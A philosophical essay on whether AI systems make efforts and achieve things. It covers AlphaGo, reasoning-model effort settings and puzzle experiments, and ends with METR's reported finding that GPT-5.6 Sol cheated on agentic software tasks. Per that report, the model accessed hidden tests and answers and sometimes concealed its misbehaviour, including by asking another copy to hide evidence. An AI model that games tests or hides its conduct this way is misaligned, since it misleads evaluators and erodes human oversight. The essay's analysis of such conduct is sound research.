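Phillip Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* (2023) that the victory over Lee has the features Bradford considers essential to an achievement, and that it is directly attributable to AlphaGo. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable in themselves because they exercise distinctively human capacities. Kieval adds that, surprisingly, her account then implies that some achievements may lack this value if a machine can achieve things.

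The argument needs AlphaGo to satisfy both of Bradford's conditions. AlphaGo clearly satisfies part of the second, because its wins were not due to luck. Before it played Lee, it had won 99.8 per cent of its games against other Go programs and beaten the European champion by five games to nil. It is much less clear that AlphaGo made an effort or understood what it was doing.

### Whether searching is making an effort

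AlphaGo's search is the most obvious candidate for effort. Without search, its policy network answers each position with a single fixed calculation, much as people answer 7 times 8 by habit. Even so, the network played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of games. Search adds work, and Silver and colleagues designed AlphaGo to spend most of its time on the middle of the game and to search for longer when the move it had tried most often did not have the best average result. A resource theorist could reasonably say that AlphaGo directed its resources towards a goal, although engineers wrote the rules for doing so.

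Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, denies that any of this was difficult for AlphaGo. Because it can play millions of games in the time a person needs for tens or hundreds, he concludes that playing Go may be "the easiest thing in the world" for it. But speed is not the same as ease, since someone who does a hundred press-ups while you do ten has not made less effort than you. AlphaGo made far more effort than Lee if effort is the amount of work done. If effort is instead the share of one's capacity that one uses, a program that keeps all its processors busy until its time runs out is also making a great effort.

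A better reason for doubt is that AlphaGo would have searched nearly as much against a beginner with the same amount of time on the clock, so how much it searched cannot show that beating Lee was difficult. Bradford's defender could answer that difficulty depends on how much effort the task requires. Without search, the policy network could have beaten a beginner but would probably have lost to Lee. On this reading, beating Lee was difficult for AlphaGo and beating a beginner would not have been, which is the right result.

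AlphaGo is harder to fit to Bradford's idea that effort exercises the will. When Lee thought for a long time about a move, he had to concentrate even though he was tired and under enormous pressure. Nothing in AlphaGo inclined it to stop searching or do something else. If the will is what keeps us going when we would prefer to stop, AlphaGo has none. The complexity of Go makes no difference. Bradford discusses a violin virtuoso who plays a very complicated piece with ease. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she also points out that speaking your own language is extremely complicated but isn't difficult for you, because it takes no effort. She allows that we can call the virtuoso's performance an achievement compared with what other violinists can do, though it isn't an achievement for him. She could say the same about AlphaGo. Beating Lee at Go is difficult for nearly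 everyone, which would explain why people were so impressed, but it doesn't follow that it was difficult for AlphaGo.

Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, thinks Bradford is wrong about the virtuoso. After months of practice, the virtuoso may be proud of playing the piece without struggling, as well as without mistakes, because the ease shows how far he has developed his skill. Bradford could say that the virtuoso's real achievement was the training. Hirji replies that if the virtuoso injured his wrist just before the concert, he would have achieved less than if he had performed, despite the same training.

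Hirji also doubts that more difficulty always makes for a better achievement. Adapting a story by Virginia Woolf, she imagines William and Judith, equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and writes masterpieces. Judith's family keeps her busy with housework and marries her off young, and she manages a few middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If Judith struggled more than William, Bradford's account implies that her achievement has more essential value than his, and even more than it would have had if she had been free to write better poems. Hirji grants that Judith showed impressive determination, but finds her life tragic because it kept her from achieving what she could have as a poet.

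In 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, had won all 100 games against the version that played Lee. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while the older version had used 48. If processing is effort, the older version probably made more effort, but it would be strange to admire its play more for that reason.

Hirji proposes that an achievement must test the limit of one of the agent's capacities, which could be the will, but also musical or creative ability. Whether Go was easy for AlphaGo would then be irrelevant, but its victory would not automatically be an achievement. Hirji means capacities that are good for a being to develop, and someone would have to show that a program has any. Lee found AlphaGo's limit in the game he won, but it is uncertain whether he tested it in the games he lost.

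### Whether the weights contain knowledge of Go

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bradford explains competence in terms of justified true beliefs about the activity, though she is open to explaining it in terms of know-how instead. The reviewer sees a problem with the emphasis on beliefs. A driver who studies internal combustion acquires many justified true beliefs about how her car works, but beyond a certain point they surely don't make her a better driver. If competence is mainly the ability to do the activity, AlphaGo's lack of any theory of Go is not a serious obstacle to calling it competent.

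Karlan thinks it implausible that AlphaGo has the beliefs and desires needed to act on reasons, and he concludes that it is unclear whether AlphaGo achieves anything when it plays. But he rejects Bradford's analysis of competence in favor of one based on an agent's capacities and dispositions. By that standard, AlphaGo's ability to find winning moves in positions nobody has seen before looks like a very good example of competence. Karlan's remaining objection, that nearly everyone agrees present-day systems lack most of what agency requires, overstates the agreement. By Butlin's criterion, for instance, learning from reward can be enough for a minimal kind of agency, and AlphaGo's training included games against itself in which it was rewarded for winning.

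The value network's estimates are the best candidates for beliefs about the game. They are usually accurate, they come from a reliable process, and the search combines them to reach conclusions that no single estimate contains. But AlphaGo can use them only to choose moves. It could not use its estimate that it had a 70 per cent chance of winning to decide whether to bet on itself, or to work out that Lee was probably worried. Stich and Evans denied that a speaker's hidden states about grammar are beliefs because those states are limited in the same way. AlphaGo therefore probably fails Bradford's condition on a strict reading, but probably meets it on the looser reading that appeals to know-how.

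The Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* objects to newspaper claims about AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game in three days without human examples. The *Guardian* had written that the program derived thousands of years of human knowledge in that time. The post replies that whatever the program derived is "entirely implicit". The program cannot tell anyone what it knows, and we can get the knowledge out only by playing against it. Human knowledge of Go, by contrast, is largely explicit, because people discuss it and write it down.

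Both players in Seoul only had to win games, so AlphaGo's achievement there doesn't depend on whether it could teach Go. The post is right that AlphaGo never wrote a book about the game, and a tradition that people can teach is worth more than the ability to win. But people other than its opponents also had some access to AlphaGo's knowledge. DeepMind's engineers could read the program's estimate of its chances at any point in a game, and the program itself produced the 1-in-10,000 figure for the 37th move. The search leaves a record of the continuations it examined and how they turned out, which is roughly what a commentator gives when explaining a move. Nobody could read off why the value network rated one position above another, but strong human players sometimes can't explain their preferences either, and say that a move just felt right.

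Bradford would not require the knowledge to be explicit in every respect. She thinks that people rarely put their ends into words, even to themselves, and that good practical reasoning doesn't have to be conscious. People don't usually wake up thinking "my end is to take a shower". This only partly supports the case that AlphaGo knew its goal, because someone on the way to the shower could say where she was going if asked, while AlphaGo couldn't answer questions.

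### Who gets the credit

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that the people who built AlphaGo deserve less credit for its victory than one would expect. They define achievements as the results of human activity, and think that how much someone has achieved depends on the value of the result, how far they caused it without luck, how much they gave up for it and whether they acted voluntarily. DeepMind's engineers did not work out AlphaGo's strategies or program them in, and its moves surprised them. Danaher and Nyholm therefore deny that the engineers were responsible, in any meaningful sense, for the particular moves that won the games. On their view, the win leaves an *achievement gap*, where something happens that would normally earn a person credit but no person has earned it.

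They worry mainly about work. When a machine takes over the skilled part of a job, the people who remain may only maintain the machine or follow its instructions, and their work may become less meaningful. Aja Huang's role in the match is an extreme example of following instructions. He placed all of AlphaGo's stones on the board, but nobody thinks he beat Lee Sedol.

Huang also helped build the program, and building it was surely an achievement. It took years of difficult work by people who understood what they were doing, so it easily meets Bradford's conditions. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that considering the achievements of teams might make the gap seem less serious, though they fear this will be little comfort to people with marginal roles. The suggestion works well for DeepMind's team, who gave up the chance to find good moves themselves and instead built something that could find them.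 Others who identified with the team might share in its success vicariously, as supporters do when their side wins.

None of this settles whether AlphaGo achieved anything. A coach can take credit for training a champion, but the champion is the one who won the final. Similarly, building a program that can beat Lee is different from beating him, which nobody at DeepMind could have done. If AlphaGo didn't achieve the victory either, then nobody did, as Danaher and Nyholm think. Kieval's position avoids leaving the victory without an achiever, but this is a reason to accept it only if every impressive result must be somebody's achievement. That seems false, since a spectacular sunset is impressive but is nobody's achievement.

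### Whether it had any value

Kieval's conclusion that some achievements may be valueless is less secure than it looks. For Bradford, making an effort is exercising the will, which is one of the things that make achievements valuable. If AlphaGo's search was an effort in her sense, AlphaGo exercised a will, and it isn't obvious why that would have no value just because AlphaGo isn't human. If the search was not an effort in her sense, the win was not difficult and so was not an achievement. A valueless achievement would require a kind of effort that is enough to make a win difficult but doesn't exercise the will. Resource theories describe such a kind, but that is not what Bradford means by effort.

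Kieval is concerned with the value an achievement has in itself, which is compatible with its being very useful. In the talk *Coopting Artificial Achievement*, Sharadin (2023) praised artificial achievements for what they give everyone else. He expects them to produce a great deal of value that is *nonrivalrous* (one person's enjoying it leaves no less for others) and *nonexcludable* (nobody can be kept from it). The records of AlphaGo's games are a good example, since any number of players can study them at once.

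Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world through "frantic efforts", there was now "an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan replies that a fighter jet can outpace Usain Bolt, and nobody thinks less of Bolt's running. The comparison is a little unfair to Lee, because a jet doesn't run, whereas AlphaGo played the same game by the same rules and its moves changed how professionals play. But Karlan is convincing on his main point, that the value of Lee's play lay mostly in the games themselves and not in his ranking. On Bradford's account, the four games Lee lost were achievements too, because he played them with great skill and effort.

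## Reasoning models with an effort setting

AlphaGo's clock and its engineers' rules determined how long it searched for a move. In many current chatbots, the user can decide how long the model works by choosing an effort level from a menu. The word "effort" suggests that the model tries harder at a higher level, but it may only mean that the calculation is longer.

These chatbots run on *reasoning models*, which are language models that write intermediate text before they answer. A language model produces one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one pass through the network, and every pass involves about the same amount of calculation. A model that has to answer 47 times 86 immediately has only one pass to work out how the answer begins. A reasoning model can first write down the partial results, 3,760 and 282, and add them in later passes. The text serves as short-term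 memory, and writing more of it allows the model to do more calculation.

According to OpenAI's documentation for programmers, a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Users don't see these tokens but pay for them. The tokens also take up room in the *context window*, which is all the text the model can work with at once. Users can set a hard limit on the number of tokens, but if the model reaches it while still reasoning, they pay and get no answer.

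### What the setting changes

The effort level is separate from the hard limit. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", although most models offer only some of them. At any level, the model uses fewer tokens for simpler tasks. Anthropic's *Effort* describes its setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", which is rather like telling an employee how thorough to be. At the low level, Claude may skip reasoning on an easy question but will still reason about a hard one, though less than it would at a higher level. The setting also affects how often Claude uses tools such as web search and how fully it explains its work.

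The company Artificial Analysis tests models on coding, science and office work and combines the results into one score. The table gives its figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*).

| Effort level | Score | Tokens written in all the tests | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
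| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

A task costs $1.42 on average at low effort and $6.24 at max. Going from low to medium adds 9 points and uses about 8 million more tokens, while going from extra high to max adds 2 points and uses 22 million more. The theory of control describes the same diminishing returns in people, for whom a fourth unit of control was not worth having even for the larger prize.

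A higher setting can also make a task cheaper. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests in which the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. At medium effort it scored 38.6 per cent and the run cost $48,090, while at max effort it scored 62.7 per cent and the run cost $26,098. A likely explanation is that the model wastes fewer moves when it reasons more before each one. If so, a lower setting can lead to more work in total.

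A high setting doesn't guarantee better work either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that changing the effort setting of OpenAI's models barely affected their accuracy on questions about what other people believe, and that heavier reasoning was associated with worse results on the more complex questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored lower than its predecessor on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Even at max effort it took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for the earlier model, so a user who complained that it hadn't tried hard enough could not have fixed this by choosing a higher setting.

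### How longer reasoning arose in training

Much of what is publicly known about the origins of long reasoning comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that described its model R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An experimental version, R1-Zero, started as an ordinary language model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that DeepSeek then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for getting the answer right and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek did not reward length, but the average response grew longer as training went on.

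*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy also rose, from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students. When the researchers took the most common of many answers to each question, the score was 86.7 per cent. The model began to go back over earlier steps, often after writing "wait" or "alternatively".

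Training did not directly reward R1-Zero for an extra line of reasoning, but could favour it because it made a correct answer more likely. By Butlin's criterion, this makes R1-Zero a minimal agent, like the CoinRun network.

Training can also lengthen a model's reasoning for reasons unrelated to correctness. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding a small model directly for longer answers made them much longer but barely changed accuracy. Even training that rewards only correct answers may produce some unnecessary length, because reasoning tends to lengthen during reinforcement learning by more than the gain in accuracy justifies, according to *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026). The length of a model's reasoning therefore doesn't show whether the model is working towards an answer or just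 writing at length.

### Harder puzzles and shorter reasoning

In June 2025, a group at Apple published an experiment that many readers took to show that reasoning models give up. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles that they could make harder a step at a time without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs need 7 moves and 10 discs need 1,023.
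- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces in a row have to change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at every size of puzzle and allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, the ordinary model it is based on. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles, and all the models scored close to zero on the hardest ones.

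In the most discussed result, the reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but began to write less near the puzzle size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues call this a limit on how the models' "reasoning effort" scales with difficulty.

The models' reasoning only partly resembles that of a pupil who works hard through an exam and gives up on the last question. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On the hardest, it often settled on a wrong solution early and used its remaining tokens without recovering, which seems closer to persisting with a mistake than to giving up. Even when the prompt contained a complete method that the models only had to carry out, they failed at about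 the same puzzle size as they did without it.

### Impossible crossings and long lists of moves

Critics replied that the experiment had measured something other than reasoning. The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that the models were partly aware of how much they could write, and that the scoring counted their response to this limit as a failure to reason. The paper's human author thanks Claude Opus for most of the writing.

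The arithmetic partly supports this. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, the 4,095 moves for 12 discs take about 41,000. The instructions also required complete lists of moves in the models' reasoning, and writing the list in both the reasoning and the answer would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit. A model that stopped because the list would not fit would not have given up on the puzzle.

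But the explanation doesn't cover the smaller puzzles. In an appendix answering their critics, Shojaee and colleagues point out that the collapse began at 7 or 8 discs. Eight discs need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens on the same assumption of 10 tokens per move, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40.

Some of the collapse might come from small errors accumulating. A model that got each move right 99 per cent of the time would complete 31 moves without error in 73 per cent of attempts, but 255 moves in only 8 per cent. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness in R1's choice of words was responsible by removing it, and R1 still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This rules out that randomness as the main cause, though a model can still make errors without it.

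The critics were clearly right about one puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that River Crossing has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original experiment included larger groups and counted failures on them against the models. The paper repeats the test using only solvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the larger groups, but they note that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though three pairs can cross in 11 trips. On an unsolvable puzzle, a model that identified it as impossible and stopped early would have done better than one that used its whole token budget.

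The length of a solution is also a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at the river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suspect the model had seen fewer large river crossings in its training text, so they compare difficulty only within each puzzle.

A system gives up only if it was trying and stops because continuing seems too hard or not worthwhile. Stopping can be sensible. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length matters mostly for questions a model can sometimes solve. On the hardest questions, accuracy stayed low however long the model reasoned. If a model could recognize such a question, the best choice under the control formula would be to reason very little about it.

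The puzzle experiment does not show that the models could tell they were likely to fail. Their reasoning might have become shorter because training had given them no pattern for continuing with puzzles of that size. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to find an internal state that represents the model's estimate of its chance of success, raise that estimate, and see whether the model kept working. Shojaee and colleagues could not do this with most of the models they tested, because the companies that own those models don't give outsiders access to their internal states.

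These models all date from early 2025, and we can infer little about current models from their limits. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves. The games differ from Shojaee's puzzles, but they also require a player to plan and carry out long sequences of moves. But Astra's score doesn't show what happens to its reasoning near the limit of its abilities.

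### Models that regulate their own reasoning

More recently, Hu and Wang (2026) tested whether the length of a model's reasoning follows the difficulty of the question. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, they gave two of OpenAI's open models six kinds of problem at three effort levels. For every kind, the models wrote more on the problems that took people longer, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.91. In 47 of 48 comparisons between simpler and more complex sums, such as adding two numbers and adding three, the models wrote more on the more complex sums.

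The effort setting, however, hardly changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic and had modest effects elsewhere. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit and that training had already fixed how the models divide their work between easy and hard problems. They acknowledge that their statistical tests, which compared only 12 pairs of results, were inconclusive. Their conclusion also may not apply to newer models, since GPT-6 Astra wrote five times as much at the max setting as at low.

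They also cite an earlier study in which a smaller model learned to reason by imitating a larger model's text. The smaller model still wrote at length, but the average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. It had learned to write text that looked like long reasoning, without learning much of the tendency to reason longer on problems that needed it.

Several groups now train models to adjust how long they reason. *DyCon* (2026) proposes that a model estimate a question's difficulty before or while it reasons, and answer quickly if the question is easy. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports that a model trained this way, which also handles images, learned to reason at moderate length about questions of medium difficulty. But longer reasoning had no clear connection with accuracy when the model had to read something off a picture, presumably because more reasoning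 doesn't correct a misreading.

*AdaThinking-E* (2026) objects that when researchers explicitly train a model to switch between quick and slow answers, the switching reflects the trainers' intentions and not the model's own understanding. The objection is reasonable if the model has only learned which topics its trainers call hard. But a pupil who has been taught to check difficult sums twice may still judge for herself which sums are difficult. Whether a model does something similar depends on what now controls the length of its reasoning, regardless of who put that control there.

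### Three ways to spend 10,000 tokens

Suppose three systems work on the same hard problem, and each writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and gets the right answer. In the *budgeted* system, a user has set the token count, and a separate program keeps the model writing until it reaches that count. The *habitual* system writes about 10,000 tokens on every problem because its training rewarded length. The *adaptive* system detects that the problem is hard and keeps going as long as further work seems worthwhile.

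We can use the control formula to describe the adaptive system's decision. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points and every thousand tokens subtracts 4. The system estimates its chance of being right at 0.6 after 6,000 tokens, 0.8 after 10,000 and 0.88 after 14,000. The totals are 60 − 24 = 36, 80 − 40 = 40 and 88 − 56 = 32, so it stops at 10,000. On an easy sum, 1,000 tokens might give it a chance of 0.95. Another thousand would raise that to only 0.98, which adds 3 points but subtracts 4, so it would stop at 1,000. The other two systems would write 10,000 tokens on the easy sum as well.

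The table shows which of them makes an effort on the hard problem according to each theory, assuming all three have the right answer as their goal.

| What effort is | Budgeted | Habitual | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force used for a goal | Not obviously | Not obviously | Not obviously |
| Resources used for a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resources the system itself directs to a goal | In part | In part | Yes |
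| Control, in an amount chosen by weighing benefit and cost | No | No | Yes |
| Action with a feeling of effort | Only if it feels | Only if it feels | Only if it feels |
| Aiming to do whatever the goal takes | No | No | Partly |

None of the three systems pushes against anything physical, so on the force theory each would need a mental force to make an effort, and Massin leaves it to others to describe forces of that kind. In the budgeted system, the separate program overcomes any inclination to stop, so any effort involved in overcoming it would not be the model's own.

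If effort is simply the use of resources for a goal, the three efforts are equal. That seems wrong for the easy sum, where the habitual system has the answer almost at once and its remaining tokens serve no purpose. It seems more acceptable for the hard problem. A person who works on something for exactly an hour because her employer told her to has still made an effort. She didn't choose how long to work, but she does decide how to use the time, and the budgeted system may likewise direct its tokens towards one method or another. So Von Kriegstein's requirement that an agent can direct its resources doesn't exclude the budgeted system altogether. Nor does it altogether exclude the habitual system, which could have a habit of writing at length and still be free to choose what to write.

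His measure of percentage-effort gives a stranger result. If the budgeted system has only 10,000 tokens, then by this measure it is trying its hardest. The adaptive system might be able to write 128,000, the most that GPT-6 Astra can produce in one response according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If it also used 10,000, it would be using about 8 per cent of its capacity. Yet only the adaptive system would have worked longer if the problem had needed it.

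The aim in the last row of the table, doing whatever it takes, is closest to what people usually want when they tell a chatbot to try harder. Neither the budgeted nor the habitual system fits this aim, because the number of tokens each one writes doesn't depend on what the problem needs. The adaptive system fits it better, but it will leave a problem unsolved if the answer isn't worth the tokens. A person who did that would be making a sensible effort, but not doing whatever it took.

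### Whether effort has to cost something

One might object that these systems can't make an effort because they don't give anything up. When GPT-6 Astra generates 10,000 tokens, the user pays 50 cents, at $50 per million tokens. The model doesn't get tired or wish it were doing something else.

Energy is not the main thing people give up when they make a mental effort, either. ARC Prize estimates that the human brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session of its games. People mostly give up time, comfort and the chance to do other things. But someone who loves mathematics and has a free afternoon with nothing better to do can work extremely hard on a problem and give up very little. Massin's tireless being also makes efforts without running short of anything. The objection seems to confuse effort with sacrifice, which requires a person to give something up. We may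 admire some efforts more than others because they involve sacrifice.

The control theory does need a cost, and the context window might supply it. GPT-6 Astra's window holds 1,050,000 tokens, so 10,000 tokens use less than 1 per cent of it, but a long task can fill a window. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with a window of 175,000 tokens. When the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations, it reasoned less before each action and scored about three times as high. Running out of room had apparently made it repeat earlier reasoning. Computing power could also be scarce if an agent had to divide a fixed amount among several tasks.

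However, a shortage of tokens is relevant to effort only when the system takes it into account, by weighing the tokens it would use against what they would achieve. A car with a small tank runs out of petrol sooner than other cars, but it doesn't slow down to save fuel. The system doesn't also have to suffer from using tokens.

Developers can encourage this by subtracting points for length during training. The trained model may weigh length against accuracy, or it may only have learned to write briefly. To find out which, an experimenter could look for an internal state that acts as the penalty for length and change it. In the example above, raising the penalty from 4 points to 6 per 1,000 tokens should make the adaptive system stop at 6,000 tokens on the hard problem, because 60 − 36 is more than 80 − 60. On the easy sum, it should still stop at 1,000. A model that had only learned to write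 briefly would have no such state to change.

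## An AI agent that cheats on its test, and what it was trying to do

For a system that weighs its work against its chance of success, cheating may be the easiest way to pass a test. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated so much that METR could not reliably measure how capable it was. METR ran the model as an *agent*, which means that a program carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results, so the model can work through a long task step by step.

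The tasks came from software work. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests, and once it obtained hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same kind of program.

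### Eleven hours, 71 hours or 270

METR was trying to measure the model's *50% time horizon*. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is not how long the model can keep running. It is how long people would need for the tasks that the agent completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the agent tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A simple curve of this kind is:

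P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person t hours, and k determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is one half, whatever k is. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the agent has a two-thirds chance of completing a 4-hour task and a one-third chance of completing a 16-hour task.

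The longest tasks strongly influence h because they show where the curve drops below one half. If an agent passes nearly all of them, the curve doesn't reach one half within the range tested, and h becomes a guess about tasks longer than any in the test. METR's three estimates show how much h depends on the treatment of cheating.

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
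|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The first follows METR's usual rule, but it depends heavily on how well METR detected the cheating. Discarding the cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval runs up to more than five years of full-time work. The last estimate is far beyond the lengths METR's tasks can measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put boots on.

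METR still concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### What a cheated task counts as

To see where the three estimates come from, suppose an agent gets ten tasks of similar length. It solves four honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three.

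- If cheating counts as failure, the agent has succeeded at 4 of 10 tasks, or 40 per cent.
- If we discard the cheated tasks, it has succeeded at 4 of 7, or 57 per cent.
- If cheating counts as success, it has succeeded at 7 of 10, or 70 per cent.

The choice depends partly on what we think the agent was attempting. Suppose a woman crosses the finishing line of a marathon first after covering part of the course by taxi. If she was competing, the organisers will disqualify her, because she attempted the race and didn't complete it. If she was only on her way to the shops, she never attempted the race, so they have no result to record. If the contest was to reach the line by any means, she won. Similarly, an agent that cheats may have attempted the task and failed to do it properly, or attempted something else, such as getting a high score. If the task required only a high score, the agent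 succeeded.

What the agent attempted matters even if METR only wants to know what it *can* do. Discarding the cheated tasks amounts to assuming that the agent would have solved them honestly at the same rate as the others. Four sevenths of three is about 1.7, and adding the four tasks it did solve honestly gives 5.7 out of ten, which is again 57 per cent. That estimate is too high if the agent cheated because it was stuck, and too low if it could have solved all three but found cheating quicker. We have to know why it cheated to tell which is the case. An agent that cheats because it is stuck has presumably tried to do the task first, while one that looks for a shortcut immediately may never have tried.

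### Trying in the definition of alignment

What an agent is trying to do also matters for safety. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a well-known definition of *alignment*, the property that safety researchers hope to give AI systems. He called a system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He repeated the idea in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he called it *intent alignment*.

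The definition separates trying from succeeding. Suppose an assistant thinks you like apples and goes to buy some, but you prefer oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned, because it is trying to do what you want but is wrong about what that is. As with Ludwig's police officer and the Harvard professor, what the assistant is trying to do depends on how it thinks of what it is doing. Christiano adds that an aligned system would also try to find out what you want.

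The definition doesn't specify why the system is trying. An assistant might do what you want only because you give it something in return, much as the reluctant chess player tries to win for her friend's sake. The definition also doesn't explain what trying is. Christiano called "trying" problematic, and "what H wants", where H is the person, even more so.

Two agents could cheat on the same task in the same way, and only one of them might be misaligned. The first thinks a high score is all the user wants, so it has made a mistake like the one about the apples. The second knows the user wants a working program but pursues the high score anyway. We can't tell which agent we have from the cheating alone.

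Concealment is better evidence that an agent knows it isn't doing what you want, since someone who thinks he is doing what you want has little reason to hide it. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid its misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence. But an agent that hides one thing may still have misunderstood another, so the concealment doesn't establish what the model was trying to do in any particular test.

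### Explaining the behaviour as a whole

One way to settle the question is to look for the aim that best explains everything the agent does. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply the theory to language models, which sometimes invent names for new things and use them to refer to those things, as would make sense if the models had beliefs and intentions. Under interpretationism, a system doesn't need to be conscious or intelligent to have such states, and even very simple creatures could have them.

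Interpretationism gives a fairly clear way to work out what the agent was trying to do in the ten tasks. The hypothesis that it wants to do each task as the user intends explains the four honest solutions but not the three cheated ones. The hypothesis that it wants to pass in whatever way looks easiest explains all seven. This second hypothesis also predicts that the agent will cheat less when honest work is easy or there is nothing to exploit, which researchers could check with new tasks.

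A model's stated preferences are only a small part of its behaviour. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment in which language models varied the quality of their work when researchers urged them to make an effort, asked them to play a role or gave them signs that the work was harmful. They did not do so when better work would have brought about outcomes that matched their stated preferences. An interpretationist should conclude that those preferences explain little beyond the statements themselves. The response to encouragement shows that "try harder" can change what a model produces, but the models may have been following instructions without wanting the result.

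The method works less well on an agent that behaves well only when someone might be watching. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. An interpretationist can answer that an honest agent and a careful cheat would still behave differently if they were sure nobody could find out. That may be true, but it doesn't help researchers who can see only the behaviour that the cheat lets them see.

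### Looking for the aim inside the model

Another approach is to look inside the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they are disposed to act on those states. They argue that the models satisfy the main philosophical theories of representation. On the second question, they think the models' behaviour in games suggests the plans that beliefs and desires would produce.

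For an agent like METR's, researchers could look for one state that represents whether the tests will pass and another that represents whether the program does what the user asked. If they changed the first state to represent the tests as certain to pass, an agent that only wanted to pass would stop working, while one that wanted a working program would continue. The agent's response would reveal its goal, even though the researchers had changed only how it represented the tests.

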